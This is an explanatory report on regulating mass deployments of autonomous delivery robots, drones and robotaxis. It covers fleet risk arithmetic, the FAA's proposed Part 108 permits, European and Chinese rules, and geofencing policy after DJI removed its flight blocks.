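# Governing the mass release of cheap autonomous robots and drones

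## What mass release means and whom the rules address

Autonomous machines are robots, drones and vehicles that do a job without a person steering them from moment to moment. For decades, most of them worked behind factory fences or in laboratories. Cheap batteries, cameras and processors have since let companies use them in public in large numbers, to carry meals along pavements, parcels through low airspace and passengers through city traffic. Aviation and road law apply to these machines, but lawmakers wrote much of that law on the assumption that each vehicle would have one responsible human, either inside it or watching it. A company with three thousand robots on the street would save no money if it assigned a person to each one.

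A mass release must meet three conditions: it involves many autonomous machines, there are too few people to watch each one, and the machines enter an open environment. An open environment is a space the releaser does not control and shares with people, animals or other machines that have not agreed to take part. Examples are streets, low airspace and the sea.

Delivery drones meet the test once a company flies them by the dozen over houses whose residents ordered nothing. Pavement robots meet it because pedestrians have to step round them. Robotaxis, which are driverless cars that sell rides, meet it because nobody sits at the wheel and other road users never agreed to their presence, even though each car costs far more than a drone. Sensors that a research institute drops overboard by the hundred and leaves to drift also meet it. Warehouse robots fail the test, however many there are, because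 the owner controls the building and decides who enters. A wedding photographer's drone fails it too, because its pilot stands below and watches it. A drone light show is a harder case because it puts hundreds of aircraft over a city. They usually fly above ground that the organisers have cleared, with a crew in attendance, so the show falls outside the definition as long as the aircraft stay over that ground.

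### The argument for many cheap robots

Low price explains why anyone would want to release machines this way, though it is not part of the definition. In the classic case for doing so, *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, Brooks and Flynn (1989), two roboticists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed exploring planets with crowds of robots weighing one or two kilograms each instead of a single large rover. They argued that space missions grow in a spiral. A mission that depends on one vehicle fails if that vehicle is lost, so engineers add testing, spare systems and better parts. These raise the price, which makes a loss still worse. Once the rover has landed, its planners hesitate to send it onto steep or loose ground, even where the science is most interesting.

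Small robots would cut two of the largest costs, lifting mass by rocket and building a one-off vehicle by hand. Each robot could also be less reliable than a lone rover, because the mission continues if one fails, and planners could plan for losses from the start. For example, suppose a single large rover has a 95 per cent chance of working, while a hundred small robots each have a 70 per cent chance and the mission needs fifty of them. About thirty of the small robots would be expected to fail. If they fail independently of one another, the chance that fewer than fifty work is below one in ten thousand, compared with a one in twenty chance of losing the large rover.

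The evidence for the proposal came from working robots, chiefly Genghis, a six-legged walker of about a kilogram that two people, with occasional help, built and debugged in twelve weeks. Genghis showed that a small robot could cross rough ground and that a few people could build one quickly. Brooks and Flynn still had to assume that a crowd of such robots would survive on Mars, which they called "a small leap of faith".

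"Out of control" in their title literally meant out of the control of people on the ground. Signals take minutes or hours to travel to another planet and back, whereas a robot with its own sensors can react at once. Dropping the link would also remove radio equipment and ground staff, which cost money and can fail. Brooks and Flynn took this idea furthest with "gnat robots", complete machines on a single silicon chip that a factory could print by the thousand. A gnat robot could signal to an orbiting laser by uncovering a tiny reflector, but it could not communicate in both directions. They compared it to a Bic pen, because it would be thrown away after use and nobody would retrieve it.

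All of this made sense for places without bystanders. In a shorter memo of December 1989, Brooks and Flynn described robots "let loose upon a planet", meaning one with no pedestrians, no other air traffic and nobody to object to litter. In *Gnat Robots*, Flynn (1987) had already imagined the same machines on Earth, where they would fly over fields and open irrigation valves, patrol warehouses, or slip down a corridor and photograph whatever a friend was doing in his office. The friend in that example has not agreed to be photographed. Once people like him are present, it matters that nobody can call back a robot without a command link, and that the thirty dead robots of the worked example would be left on somebody's pavement.

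### What changes with number

An error that is rare for a single robot can be frequent across a large fleet. Starship Technologies delivers food and groceries with pavement robots. Its paper *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 3,000 robots making more than 125,000 road crossings a day, or about 42 each. If, purely for illustration, a robot misjudges one crossing in a million, a single robot would make an error about once every 65 years, and the fleet would make one about every eight days. If each of *n* attempts independently goes wrong with probability *p*, the expected number of errors is *np* and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For this fleet, that chance is about 12 per cent on any given day and 98 per cent over a month.

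Waymo, Google's robotaxi affiliate, had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to the company's own comparison, reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so even the lower rate means some 33 injury crashes every three months, where human drivers would have had nearly 190. Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold by the end of 2027, as DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. If it does, and each car drives as much as now with the same crash rate, the count will rise to nearly 170 a quarter. A regulator looking at the rate can be right to see a safety success while a city looking at the number of crashes is right to see a growing problem, particularly where robotaxi trips add to human driving instead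 of replacing it.

Machines also get in one another's way. Ten machines form 45 possible pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Most of those pairs never meet. But if the area stays the same and nothing routes the machines apart, encounters grow roughly with the square of the number of machines, so doubling the drones over a town leads to about four times as many close passes.

Shared software causes a different problem, because an error in one copy is in every copy. Many machines can then fail in the same way at the same time, which is called common-mode failure. If each robot in a fleet of 3,000 has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking down on a given day, about 30 will stop daily and seldom more than 45. If instead a shared fault has a 1 per cent chance each day of stopping every robot, the average is still 30 a day, but on average one day in 100 all 3,000 block the pavement together,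 and on the other days none stop. A recovery crew sized for the average can handle the independent breakdowns but is close to useless against the shared fault.

This is also where the 1989 argument applies least well to present-day fleets. A group of robots is more reliable than its individual members only to the extent that they fail independently. Mass production makes the robots alike, and sending a software update to all of them on the same night makes them more alike, so they are more likely to fail together.

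Finally, lost machines accumulate. If an operator fails to recover 200 units a year and each takes twenty years to fall apart, about 4,000 will eventually be lying in fields or on the seabed, even if the operator never increases the number it releases each year.

### Fleets and swarms

A large number of machines can operate as either a fleet or a swarm. A fleet is a group of machines run by one operator, usually through central software that sends each one its task. A swarm is a group whose joint behaviour arises from local interactions, without a central controller. A drone light show in which one computer assigns every aircraft its path in advance is a fleet, though news reports often call such shows swarms.

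Genghis is a small example of coordination without a controller, since each of its legs followed its own simple rules. A raised leg swung forward by itself, which made the other five legs push back a little against the ground and move the body forward. The raised leg then came down and the next one lifted. Only five of the robot's 57 simple control circuits had any central role. Brooks and Flynn wanted whole groups of robots to work in a similar way, such as a hundred robots that would pile up lunar soil like an ant colony, out of contact with Earth.

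People who have to keep order can halt a fleet from one place, but a bad instruction sent from there reaches every machine. A swarm has no central point of control, so the operator has to change its behavior by altering the rules each member carries or the surroundings to which the members respond. If all its members run the same code, a swarm is no safer than a fleet from common-mode failure. Many real systems mix the two forms, with central software choosing the destinations and each machine avoiding obstacles on its own.

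Two research fields study how such groups behave and how engineers might design them. In evolutionary robotics, researchers design robot bodies or controllers by repeatedly varying them and keeping the versions that perform best. Multi-agent research examines what happens when several machines or programs that make their own decisions share an environment, including cooperation, competition and congestion.

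### Who answers for a machine

The law mostly deals with people and companies, and two roles matter throughout. The operator is the person or company legally responsible for a machine's use, whether or not anyone is steering it. The manufacturer designs and builds the machine and is responsible for its condition when it leaves the factory. A farmer who buys a spraying drone is its operator but not its manufacturer. In robot delivery, one company often fills both roles. Serve Robotics (2026), for example, designs the hardware and software for the pavement robots it operates to deliver restaurant meals.

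Product rules decide which machines a company may make, import or sell. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, has such powers over drones. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones* (2026), FCC rules in force since 13 October 2026 deny authorisation to devices containing digital components from companies on a government list, and extend the marketing restrictions to online marketplaces. A separate FCC proposal would ban the import and sale of foreign "military-grade" drones, including those that can swarm. Product rules apply to every unit before anyone switches it on, but they do little to control where buyers fly their drones or how many they fly at once.

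Rules on use address that gap. In the United States, the main rule for commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) is Part 107, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced in 2016. The National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* explains that Part 107 requires a certified remote pilot, who is responsible for compliance and must generally keep the drone in sight. Flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) requires an individual waiver.

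Besides preventing collisions, the sight requirement indirectly limits mass release, because one pilot can watch only a few aircraft and a company that wants to fly more drones has to hire more pilots. Routine flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) would remove that limit. The FAA nevertheless wants to allow it, and in *Drone Normalization* (2026) the agency sets out to let drones operate "at scale" and to replace case-by-case waivers with a general rule, the proposed Part 108. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the proposal was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

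### How many machines are in use

Registration figures give a first idea of scale, though they combine counts of drones and people. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) listed 837,513 registrations in November 2025. Of these, 453,635 were commercial drones, which owners register individually. Another 371,334 were recreational flyers, who register once, however many drones they own. The rest were paper registrations. In the compendium to its 2026 aerospace forecast, the FAA counted 424,516 active commercial aircraft at the end of 2025. It estimated the active recreational fleet at about 1.55 million, with a range of 0.41 to 1.93 million. The range is wide because the agency has to infer the number of drones per hobbyist, partly from a survey. It also uses that survey to estimate flights, because drone operators, unlike airlines, have no general duty to report their activity.

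Very little of this is mass release. The FAA found 1.16 certified remote pilots for every active commercial aircraft, and three quarters of the commercial operators who answered its survey had registered two drones or fewer. Companies paid to deliver parcels by drone beyond the pilot's sight generally need an air-carrier certificate under another rule, Part 135. By the FAA's count, only seven drone operators held one in 2025.

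Ground robots and driverless cars are fewer than drones and have far fewer owners. Starship has 3,000 robots, and Serve Robotics reported 2,000 deployed in 20 US cities at the end of 2025. Press figures from DiMauro put Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 cars in October 2026, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. These three companies are responsible for about 9,000 machines on streets and pavements, while the 424,516 commercial drones have well over 100,000 owners.

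## Permission before release: fleet limits, areas and operators

A mass release is easiest to limit before it starts. To get a waiver for flights beyond visual line of sight, a company must show the FAA, among other things, how its drones will detect and avoid other aircraft, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, complained in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that relying on waivers had allowed new uses but kept them small.

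Part 108 would replace most of this case-by-case bargaining with standard limits on the fleet, the aircraft and the area. Operators within the limits could expect quick permission, while those wanting to exceed them would face closer review.

### Permits and certificates

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes the proposal's two kinds of authorisation. An operating permit would cover lower-risk work with a limited fleet, and the agency could issue it promptly. An operating certificate would cover heavier aircraft, larger fleets and riskier flights. The FAA would review the planned operation thoroughly before issuing a certificate and supervise the operator more closely afterwards. The operator would also need a training programme and a safety management system, which is a standing procedure for finding and correcting hazards.

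The proposed rule would create eight categories of permit and four of certificate, according to Pillsbury's law firm summary, *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*. The fullest list of permit limits is in another firm's summary, DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). The table below follows that list, except that it includes both reported figures for agriculture. Its last column shows the most densely populated category, out of five, in which a permit holder could fly.

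| Permit | Maximum weight, loaded | Active aircraft | Highest density category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 55 lb (25 kg) | 100 | 3 |
| Agriculture | 1,320 lb (600 kg) | 25 or 10 (summaries differ) | 1 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 lb (50 kg) | 25 | 3 |
| Civic interest (under a government contract) | 110 lb | 25 | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 110 lb | 50 | 2 |
| Training | 1,320 lb | 10 | 1 |
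| Flight testing | 1,320 lb | no limit | 1 |
| Recreation | 55 lb | 1 | 3 |

DLA Piper gives the agricultural limit as 10 aircraft, while Pillsbury and the surveying company Woolpert, in its *Part 108*, give 25. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because DLA Piper lists the same three numbers for agriculture as for training, and the 10 may have been copied from the training entry by mistake. A farmer planning a fleet of 15 would still need to check the proposal itself, published at 90 FR 38212 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

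In the table, weight and fleet size trade off against the number of people below. A permit would allow a 1,320-pound aircraft, 24 times the weight of the heaviest permitted delivery drone, to fly only over the least populated land (Category 1). Test flights would have no fleet limit, but they too would have to stay in Category 1.

A delivery operator would need an FAA certificate instead of a permit to fly more than 100 aircraft, and neither law firm lists a fixed maximum for certificate holders. Large operators would pass the permit limit early. Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, plans up to 75 launch sites in the Houston area with up to 24 aircraft each, according to AVweb's *FAA Reviews Wing Drone Delivery Expansion In Houston*. A permit would cover four full sites, while the whole plan allows for up to 1,800 aircraft, 18 times the permit limit.

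### Approval of the area

The density categories run from remote land in Category 1 to the centres of major cities in Category 5. The FAA proposes to sort places into these categories using LandScan USA, a population map, according to the aviation lawyer Nilsson (2025). Category 3 includes suburbs, and the agency expects delivery permit holders to make most of their drops in housing developments, as quoted by Supply Chain Dive. A permit would therefore be enough for suburban home delivery, the best-known use of delivery drones. Operators would need a certificate for Category 4 and 5 areas, and none could fly over a large open-air gathering such as a concert or a crowded park.

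An operator would also need the FAA's approval for the area it wanted to use. It would submit the boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights and the places for take-off, landing and loading. It would have to ensure radio coverage across the area and have a procedure for losing contact with an aircraft. Flights would generally stay at or below 400 feet (120 metres) and start from sites with controlled access. The geofences that keep an aircraft inside the approved boundary are a separate safeguard.

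In comments summarised by DLA Piper (2025), farm operators argued that the scheme would regulate a spraying drone in a remote field about as heavily as parcel delivery in a city. The permit table partly addresses this complaint by giving agriculture a far higher weight limit, but it does not reduce the fixed cost of security checks, records and training, which is harder for a small spraying business to absorb than for a delivery company.

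The proposal gives drones priority over crewed aircraft in "shielded areas", which include the space within 50 feet of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines, if the infrastructure owner consents. The National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA), which represents crop-spraying pilots, criticised this arrangement in its *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025). It argued that a railway company is very unlikely to know when a plane will spray the field beside its tracks. It also cited a University of North Dakota study, done for the FAA's research programme, which found that spraying aircraft regularly fly within 25 feet of power lines.

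The FAA had called the chance of such an encounter remote, which NAAA took to mean once every one to ten years on the agency's risk scale. NAAA asked for the data behind that judgement and complained that the agency had not put its safety risk assessment in the public docket. The request matters beyond spraying because an expected number of events per year depends on how much traffic is assumed. If ten times as many drones fly along the same power lines among the same crewed aircraft, an encounter expected once in ten years would be expected once a year.

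Residents have less say over new drone delivery hubs than before. Deliveries now take place under Part 135, the air-carrier rule, and each new hub used to need its own environmental assessment. The FAA produced more than 20 of these between 2021 and 2025, and all ended in a finding of no significant impact, DroneXL reports. Each assessment gave the town the hub's address and a deadline for comments, though not the power to block it. On 28 July 2026 the agency signed a single national assessment. Operators whose plans fall within it can skip further environmental review, and the rest face a narrower one. Neither route includes a set public comment period. Towns keep their power over land use, though a hub on an existing car park or rooftop may need no local permit.

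The draft of that national assessment covered up to 1,150 deliveries per hub on an average day, a threshold the FAA chose mainly because of noise (DRONELIFE, 2025). Wing expects about 400 a day from each Houston site, but 75 such sites would make 30,000 deliveries a day between them, and 75 sites at the threshold would make 86,250. A limit on each hub protects its neighbours from one very busy site but does not limit total traffic over the city.

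### Acceptance of the aircraft and the operator

The FAA examines and certifies the design of a conventional aircraft. Under Part 108, the manufacturer would test its drone against standards that industry bodies write and the FAA accepts, then declare to the agency that the drone complies. The manufacturer would also set the drone's limits for speed, weather and range, and operators would have to stay within them.

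This is faster and cheaper, and small drones change too often for a process designed around airliners. But the company selling the aircraft also supplies the evidence that it is safe. The limit of 100 aircraft gives little protection against a fault that the manufacturer's tests miss. Five hundred small operators could each fly 100 drones of the same model, and one bad update from the manufacturer could bring down all 50,000.

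The operating company would have to train its staff and would be responsible for their work. Nobody would need a pilot's certificate, not even the flight coordinators who oversee the aircraft and intervene when necessary. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) would check supervisors and coordinators against watchlists and immigration and criminal records. Delivery companies would also need a security programme.

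The proposal also requires a separate registration number for every aircraft. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025) objected that some operators register thousands of airframes at once and replace them much faster than airlines replace aeroplanes, so the requirement would overwhelm the FAA's registry and could exhaust the supply of numbers. NBAA suggested instead using the serial number that each drone already broadcasts through Remote ID. That would still identify each aircraft, and a register that falls months behind is of little use to an agency trying to count a fleet.

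In principle, an operator could exceed a Part 108 fleet limit by getting a waiver under Section 927 of a 2024 aviation law. That section lets the FAA waive any of its regulations for certain drone operations without finding that the flights benefit the public, according to Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority*. The agency must still judge the operation safe. In April 2026, it said it would consider four grounds for such waivers, including novelty and minimal public impact, and that one of them could be enough.

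### Where the rule stands

All these limits are proposals, and any of the numbers could change in the final rule. The FAA (2025) published them on 7 August 2025, almost a year after Congress's deadline for a proposal. Congress required the final rule within another 16 months, by 7 December 2026. Under an executive order, it was due earlier, by early April 2026 according to DLA Piper. AVweb reported that the final text had been at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs since 10 July and was still there as the December deadline approached.

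Right of way has had more public attention than fleet size. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments touched on it, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened the proposal for comment in January. The reopening covered right of way and the equipment that makes aircraft visible to one another, but not the fleet limits.

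The FAA estimates that drone deliveries under Part 108 may begin one to two years after it issues the rule, because industry bodies must first write the technical standards and the agency must then accept them.

### Permission in Europe and China

The European Union relies much less on fixed numbers. Its main drone regulation, Implementing Regulation 2019/947, sorts operations into three categories by risk. The open category, which needs no prior authorisation, covers drones under 25 kilograms that stay within sight, below 120 metres and away from crowds. The certified category covers the riskiest operations, such as carrying passengers, and requires certification of both the aircraft and the operator, much as in ordinary aviation. Most commercial flights beyond visual line of sight fall between the two, in the specific category, where the operator usually has to assess the risk of its operation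 and obtain authorisation from the national aviation authority.

The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation regulators developed. The operator first works out a ground-risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. It can lower the class with measures such as a parachute. It then rates the chance of meeting crewed aircraft in that airspace. The two results give one of six assurance levels, and the level determines how much proof the operator must provide about its training, its maintenance and the aircraft's design.

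A European operator can therefore fly a large fleet without exceeding a numerical limit, provided its evidence is good enough. Approval takes longer, however, because the authority has to examine an argument, whereas an FAA official would mostly compare a permit application with a list. Trusted European operators can earn a certificate that lets them authorise some of their own operations.

Interim regulations from China's State Council, in force since January 2024, let drones of up to 25 kilograms fly without prior approval in designated airspace, generally below 120 metres. Group flights still need approval, as do flights controlled through mobile-phone masts or the internet, which is how a delivery company would normally run a fleet. The operator must apply to the air traffic authority by noon the day before and should have an answer by nine that evening. An operator with regular flights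 in a fixed area can obtain a longer approval and then file its plans each day. Most organisations that fly anything above the smallest class also need an operating certificate, with an exception for ordinary farm drones.

Like the European regulation, the Chinese regulation sets no maximum fleet size. But its daily filing gives the authority a current list of the group and network flights planned for the same airspace, which a one-off permit does not provide. Officials can use this list to refuse or delay a flight when the area is already full.

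### How much risk a fleet adds

A simple formula shows what these limits can do for people on the ground. The expected number of people hit in a year is

*people hit per year = N × H × c × A × D*

where *N* is the number of machines, *H* the hours each one flies in a year, *c* the number of crashes per flight hour, *A* the area on the ground that a falling machine strikes and *D* the number of people per unit of area.

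Suppose an operator has 100 drones, the delivery permit limit, and each flies 1,000 hours a year. Suppose also that there is one crash every 10,000 flight hours, each crash strikes an area of 5 square metres, and 1,000 people live in each square kilometre. These numbers are illustrative.

- The fleet flies 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 hours a year.
- At one crash per 10,000 hours, it has 10 crashes a year.
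- A density of 1,000 people per square kilometre is 0.001 per square metre, so an area of 5 square metres contains 0.005 people on average.
- The expected number of people hit is 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 a year, or one person every 20 years.

Most people would probably accept that from a useful service. But if 1,000 operators each run a fleet like this one, their 100,000 drones will crash 10,000 times and hit 50 people a year. This can happen even though every operator keeps to its limit and each fleet will probably go for years without hitting anyone.

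The formula assumes that everyone is outdoors and spread evenly over the ground. Roofs protect most people most of the time, which makes 50 too high, but drones that crash near their drop-off points fall where customers are waiting, which makes it too low. Not everyone who is hit would die, and a two-kilogram drone may injure someone where a 25-kilogram drone would kill them. The formula also leaves out drones that hit cars or crewed aircraft.

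It does explain why Part 108 pairs heavy aircraft with sparsely populated land. A large spraying drone might strike 50 square metres when it crashes, ten times the delivery drone's area, but fly where only 10 people live per square kilometre. Each crash would then hit 0.0005 people on average, a tenth of the figure for the delivery drone in the suburb.

The permit table limits the number of aircraft, the density of people and, through weight, the area a crash strikes. The manufacturer's declaration is meant to keep the crash rate down. But the table has no limit on flying hours. If two companies each have 100 of the same drones, one that flies each drone 3,000 hours a year adds three times the risk of one that flies each for 1,000. The number of daily flights that operators declare for their area would measure exposure better than fleet size.

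The crash rate is the hardest term to know in advance, but operators can estimate it fairly soon once a fleet is flying. If a model flies 30,000 hours without a crash, a regulator can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below one in 10,000 hours. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would fly those hours in under four months. Showing a rate below one in a million hours would take the same fleet 30 years without a crash. Under the proposal, operators would report each drone's flight hours by make and model, along with unplanned landings and losses of control, so the FAA would have most of the data it needs for this calculation.

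It is less certain that the FAA would use the data well. NAAA quotes a June 2025 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, who found discrepancies in the FAA's records of flights beyond visual line of sight. The inspector general warned that FAA officials could not be sure they had accurate information for making rules until the agency automated how it enters and checks data.

### Whether to cap the total

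Europe's risk method, SORA, does not limit total harm either, because its target is a rate. For people on the ground, it aims for no more than about one death per million flight hours. The example operator's drones hit 0.05 people in 100,000 hours, or one person per two million hours, so the operator would meet the target even if every hit were fatal. So would each of the 1,000 operators, although their drones together hit 50 people a year.

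A limit on each operator still restricts how many aircraft one incompetent company or one stolen password can affect, and it matches the size of the fleet to the amount of supervision the FAA has given the company. To limit the total number of aircraft, the agency would also have to limit the number of operators. A company might get around its own limit by dividing its drones among subsidiaries, each with its own permit, unless the agency counted them as one operator.

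In December 2017, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors limited pavement delivery robots to three per company and nine citywide. Companies could use them only for testing, mainly in industrial districts with few pedestrians, and a person had to stay within 30 feet (9 metres) of each robot. The rules followed complaints that robots would crowd out pedestrians, particularly older and disabled people.

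San Francisco's cap was so low that no mass release could begin under it. The delivery company Postmates got the first permit in 2019. Its robot division later became Serve Robotics, whose fleet at the end of 2025 was more than 200 times the city's original allowance. San Francisco kept its pavements clear for a while, but it gave up the chance to learn from a larger trial on its own streets, and the industry grew elsewhere. The cap was not the only factor, since state laws, pavement widths and the density of restaurants also affect where companies send robots.

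The best argument for a total cap is that each new operator burdens people who have no dealings with it. Residents hear every drone overhead, whoever owns it, and close passes between drones increase faster than the number of drones unless something routes them apart. An operator deciding whether to add 50 drones has little reason to consider the trouble they would cause for its competitors' fleets. A cap is also easier to raise than to lower. Once companies have bought the drones and customers rely on them, a regulator that finds the crash rate higher than promised will struggle to withdraw permission.

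But a cap on numbers treats a safe drone and a dangerous one alike. Suppose a regulator decides that drones may hit at most one person a year. With the figures used above, that allows 2,000 drones. If manufacturers cut the crash rate to one in 100,000 hours, the same limit would allow 20,000. A fixed cap of 2,000 would give them no reason to do so, since operators could not fly any more drones by switching to a safer model.

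Someone also has to decide which companies get places under the cap. If the regulator allocates them in order of application, the first companies keep out later and possibly better ones. An auction favours the companies with the most money. A cap may also preserve a danger that drones would have reduced. Fifty people hit by drones is a bad result if the parcels would not otherwise have been sent, but possibly a good one if the drones replaced enough van journeys to prevent several hundred road injuries. The formula counts only the harm that drones do, so it gives the same result in both cases.

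A single national number would be the worst form of cap, because the risk that matters is how much accumulates over the same people. Under the assumptions that give 50 people hit a year over suburbs, a thousand operators over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre would hit one person every two years. A limit on expected injuries and noise in each area would account for this difference, and it would reward operators for flying safer or quieter drones.

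The FAA's fact sheet describes approval of each operator's area but no limit on the combined traffic of all the operators in it. The agency would already have much of the information needed for such a limit, because every operator would have to declare the boundaries of its area and its approximate number of daily flights. The FAA could simply add up the flights declared for overlapping areas.

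## Keeping machines inside permitted areas

An approved area protects the people outside it only if the machines stay inside. This is fairly easy for pavement robots, because one that loses track of its position can stop, and a stopped robot usually does no more than block the way. A drone that stops its motors falls, so it has to keep flying or find somewhere to land while its software or operator deals with the fault.

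Drone makers and operators rely on several layers of containment. The drone stores a map of forbidden zones and estimates its own position. A geofence, a software boundary, uses both to either warn the pilot or hold the drone back. If the radio link drops, the drone follows a lost-link routine set before take-off. A flight termination system can force it down, and the drone's battery limits how far it can stray. Any of these layers can fail, and one fault can disable several at once.

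### Maps and positions

A geofence works only for boundaries that are on its map. Permanent zones around airports seldom change, but aviation authorities also close airspace for a few hours or days, such as over a wildfire or a stadium, and a map downloaded last week will not include a new closure. The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) has objected to a restriction in Minneapolis that in effect moved with Department of Homeland Security vehicles, according to PetaPixel's *NPPA Raises Constitutional Concerns Over FAA's Proposed Drone Limits* (2026). A stored map can show such a zone only if someone keeps transmitting the vehicles' positions.

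A drone usually estimates its position from satellite signals such as GPS, combined with readings from motion sensors and an altimeter. Reflections from tall buildings can shift the estimate by many metres. Jammers drown out the signals, while spoofers replace them with false ones. Spoofing is harder to handle than jamming because the receiver reports a plausible but false position instead of reporting that it has none. The geofence software can then work correctly and still let the drone leave its permitted area.

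The geofence also has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. A drone flying at 20 metres per second with a one-second delay before braking travels 20 metres before it begins to slow. If it then slows by 4 metres per second every second, it needs another 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. Adding 5 metres for position error, the geofence must trigger braking at least 75 metres from the boundary, and earlier in a tailwind. In a park 200 metres across, that leaves a strip 50 metres wide for flight at full speed.

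### Warning or blocking

Some geofences only warn the pilot, while others prevent take-off or stop the drone at the edge. DJI, the Chinese company that leads the market for small drones, introduced geofencing voluntarily in 2013. After one of its drones crashed in the White House grounds in January 2015, DJI responded with an update to disable its drones within 15.5 miles (25 kilometres) of downtown Washington and to close off zones around more than 10,000 airports (Kedmey, 2015). The software compared the drone's GPS position with a map, warned the user near a restricted area and kept the drone from entering it (Fortune, 2015).

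DJI stopped blocking flights in its US no-fly zones on 13 January 2025. An update to its flight apps replaced the company's own zones with FAA data and turned the former no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where pilots see an alert but can fly on. DJI (2025) argued that regulators now publish their own zones, that Remote ID makes enforcement easier and that the operator bears final responsibility. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, added that no regulator had required geofencing in the decade since DJI introduced it and that it "was never going to stop a bad actor", as quoted by DroneXL (2025).

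AOPA's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* reports that some observers suspected the change was retaliation for American restrictions on DJI. The company denied this, and the timing supports its denial, because DJI had made the same change in Britain, Belgium, Germany and France a year earlier.

Brendan Schulman, who once held Welsh's job, objected that DJI had replaced an automatic barrier with "warnings that the user can choose to ignore", in a post quoted by the drone-detection company SkySafe. Welsh is right that a determined offender could get round the block, but careless pilots are probably far more numerous. In a later proposal on sensitive sites, the FAA (2026) judged that most drone operators do not realise the risk they may pose there. Even a block that pilots can bypass delays them. An employee of a counter-drone company recalled in Commercial UAV News that one such delay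 let police find and speak to a pilot before take-off. This is a single anecdote from someone with a commercial interest, but the mechanism is believable.

Remote ID is a weak substitute because it helps find the pilot after a drone has entered the wrong place, and it misses some drones. Days before the American change, a DJI drone damaged an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The drone weighed under 250 grams and may not have needed Remote ID, so the FBI expected to need to trace the pilot by other means, according to The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports, wildfires*. The collision is poor evidence against the change because the old system was still in force.

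Later evidence does not establish what effect DJI's removal of its geofence had either. Commercial UAV News (2025) reported that Dedrone, which sells drone detection, counted more than 12,600 violations of no-fly zones around American events in 2024, up 8 per cent on 2023. Because the count was already rising before DJI removed the block, a further rise in 2025 would not show that the removal was to blame. In June 2026 a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet on the approach to New York's JFK airport, though an inspection found no damage, according to ASIS's *Drone Reports Near U.S. Airports Reflect Rising Issue for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The account does not connect the incident with the missing geofence.

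No published study appears to isolate the effect of the change, but researchers could do so in Europe, where DJI removed its blocks in stages. It removed them in Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024, in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June, and in the remaining EU countries in January 2025. Researchers could compare incursions reported during 2024 in the first group, which had lost the blocks, with those in the last group, which still had them. They would need to allow for differences in flying and reporting.

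The European Union requires most drones to warn pilots about possible airspace breaches, but generally does not require them to prevent those breaches. Under Delegated Regulation 2019/945, which sets its product rules, the classes that cover most ready-made drones between 250 grams and 25 kilograms must have "geo-awareness". These drones must accept the map data that national authorities publish, alert the pilot to a possible breach, and give notice when their positioning is too poor for the alerts to work. Manufacturers may add a function that blocks breaches. Class C6 drones, which operators can fly beyond visual line of sight under a standard procedure, must be able to keep themselves within a volume of airspace that the operator programs. In the United States, the FAA told The Verge that it does not require manufacturers to include geofencing.

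The extra demand on class C6 makes sense. DJI's appeal to the operator's responsibility depends on a pilot being there to read the warning and steer away. When one person oversees dozens of drones, a warning may go unread while they deal with several others. A drone at 20 metres per second travels 600 metres in half a minute, so the software has to keep it inside the permitted area without waiting for the operator to respond.

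### Restrictions around fixed sites

In May 2026 the FAA proposed a process for restricting drone flights around refineries, prisons, amusement parks and similar places. Congress had ordered such a process in 2016. The owner or operator of a permanent site could apply for an "unmanned aircraft flight restriction" if the site belonged to one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors and met the criteria for that sector. A road bridge, for example, would have to be at least half a mile long and carry at least 50,000 vehicles a day. The railway industry asked for restrictions along about 140,000 miles of track, but the FAA refused because closures on that scale would conflict with the public's right to fly.

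Each applicant would have to prove the need for a restriction by describing the drone activity already taking place over the site, the assets a drone could damage and the consequences of such damage. It would also have to show that it had first taken reasonable steps of its own, such as controlling access on the ground, and it would need a receiver for Remote ID signals. If the FAA found the case sufficient, it would invite public comment for at least 30 days before deciding. A restriction would last up to five years and could be renewed. It would have to lie within the site's property lines and would normally extend no higher than 400 feet (120 metres).

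Drones could still cross a standard restriction under Part 107, the proposed Part 108, the air-carrier rule used for deliveries, the crop-spraying rule or the general flight rules, if the operator held the necessary certificate or permit. Government flights could cross too. Each drone would have to broadcast Remote ID and cross in the shortest practicable time, and its operator would have to notify the FAA and the site manager, who could not refuse the flight. A delivery company could therefore fly its fleet over a refinery, but a hobbyist without a certificate could not fly there. In effect, the restriction would separate drones that the authorities can identify from those they cannot, but would do little to reduce traffic overhead.

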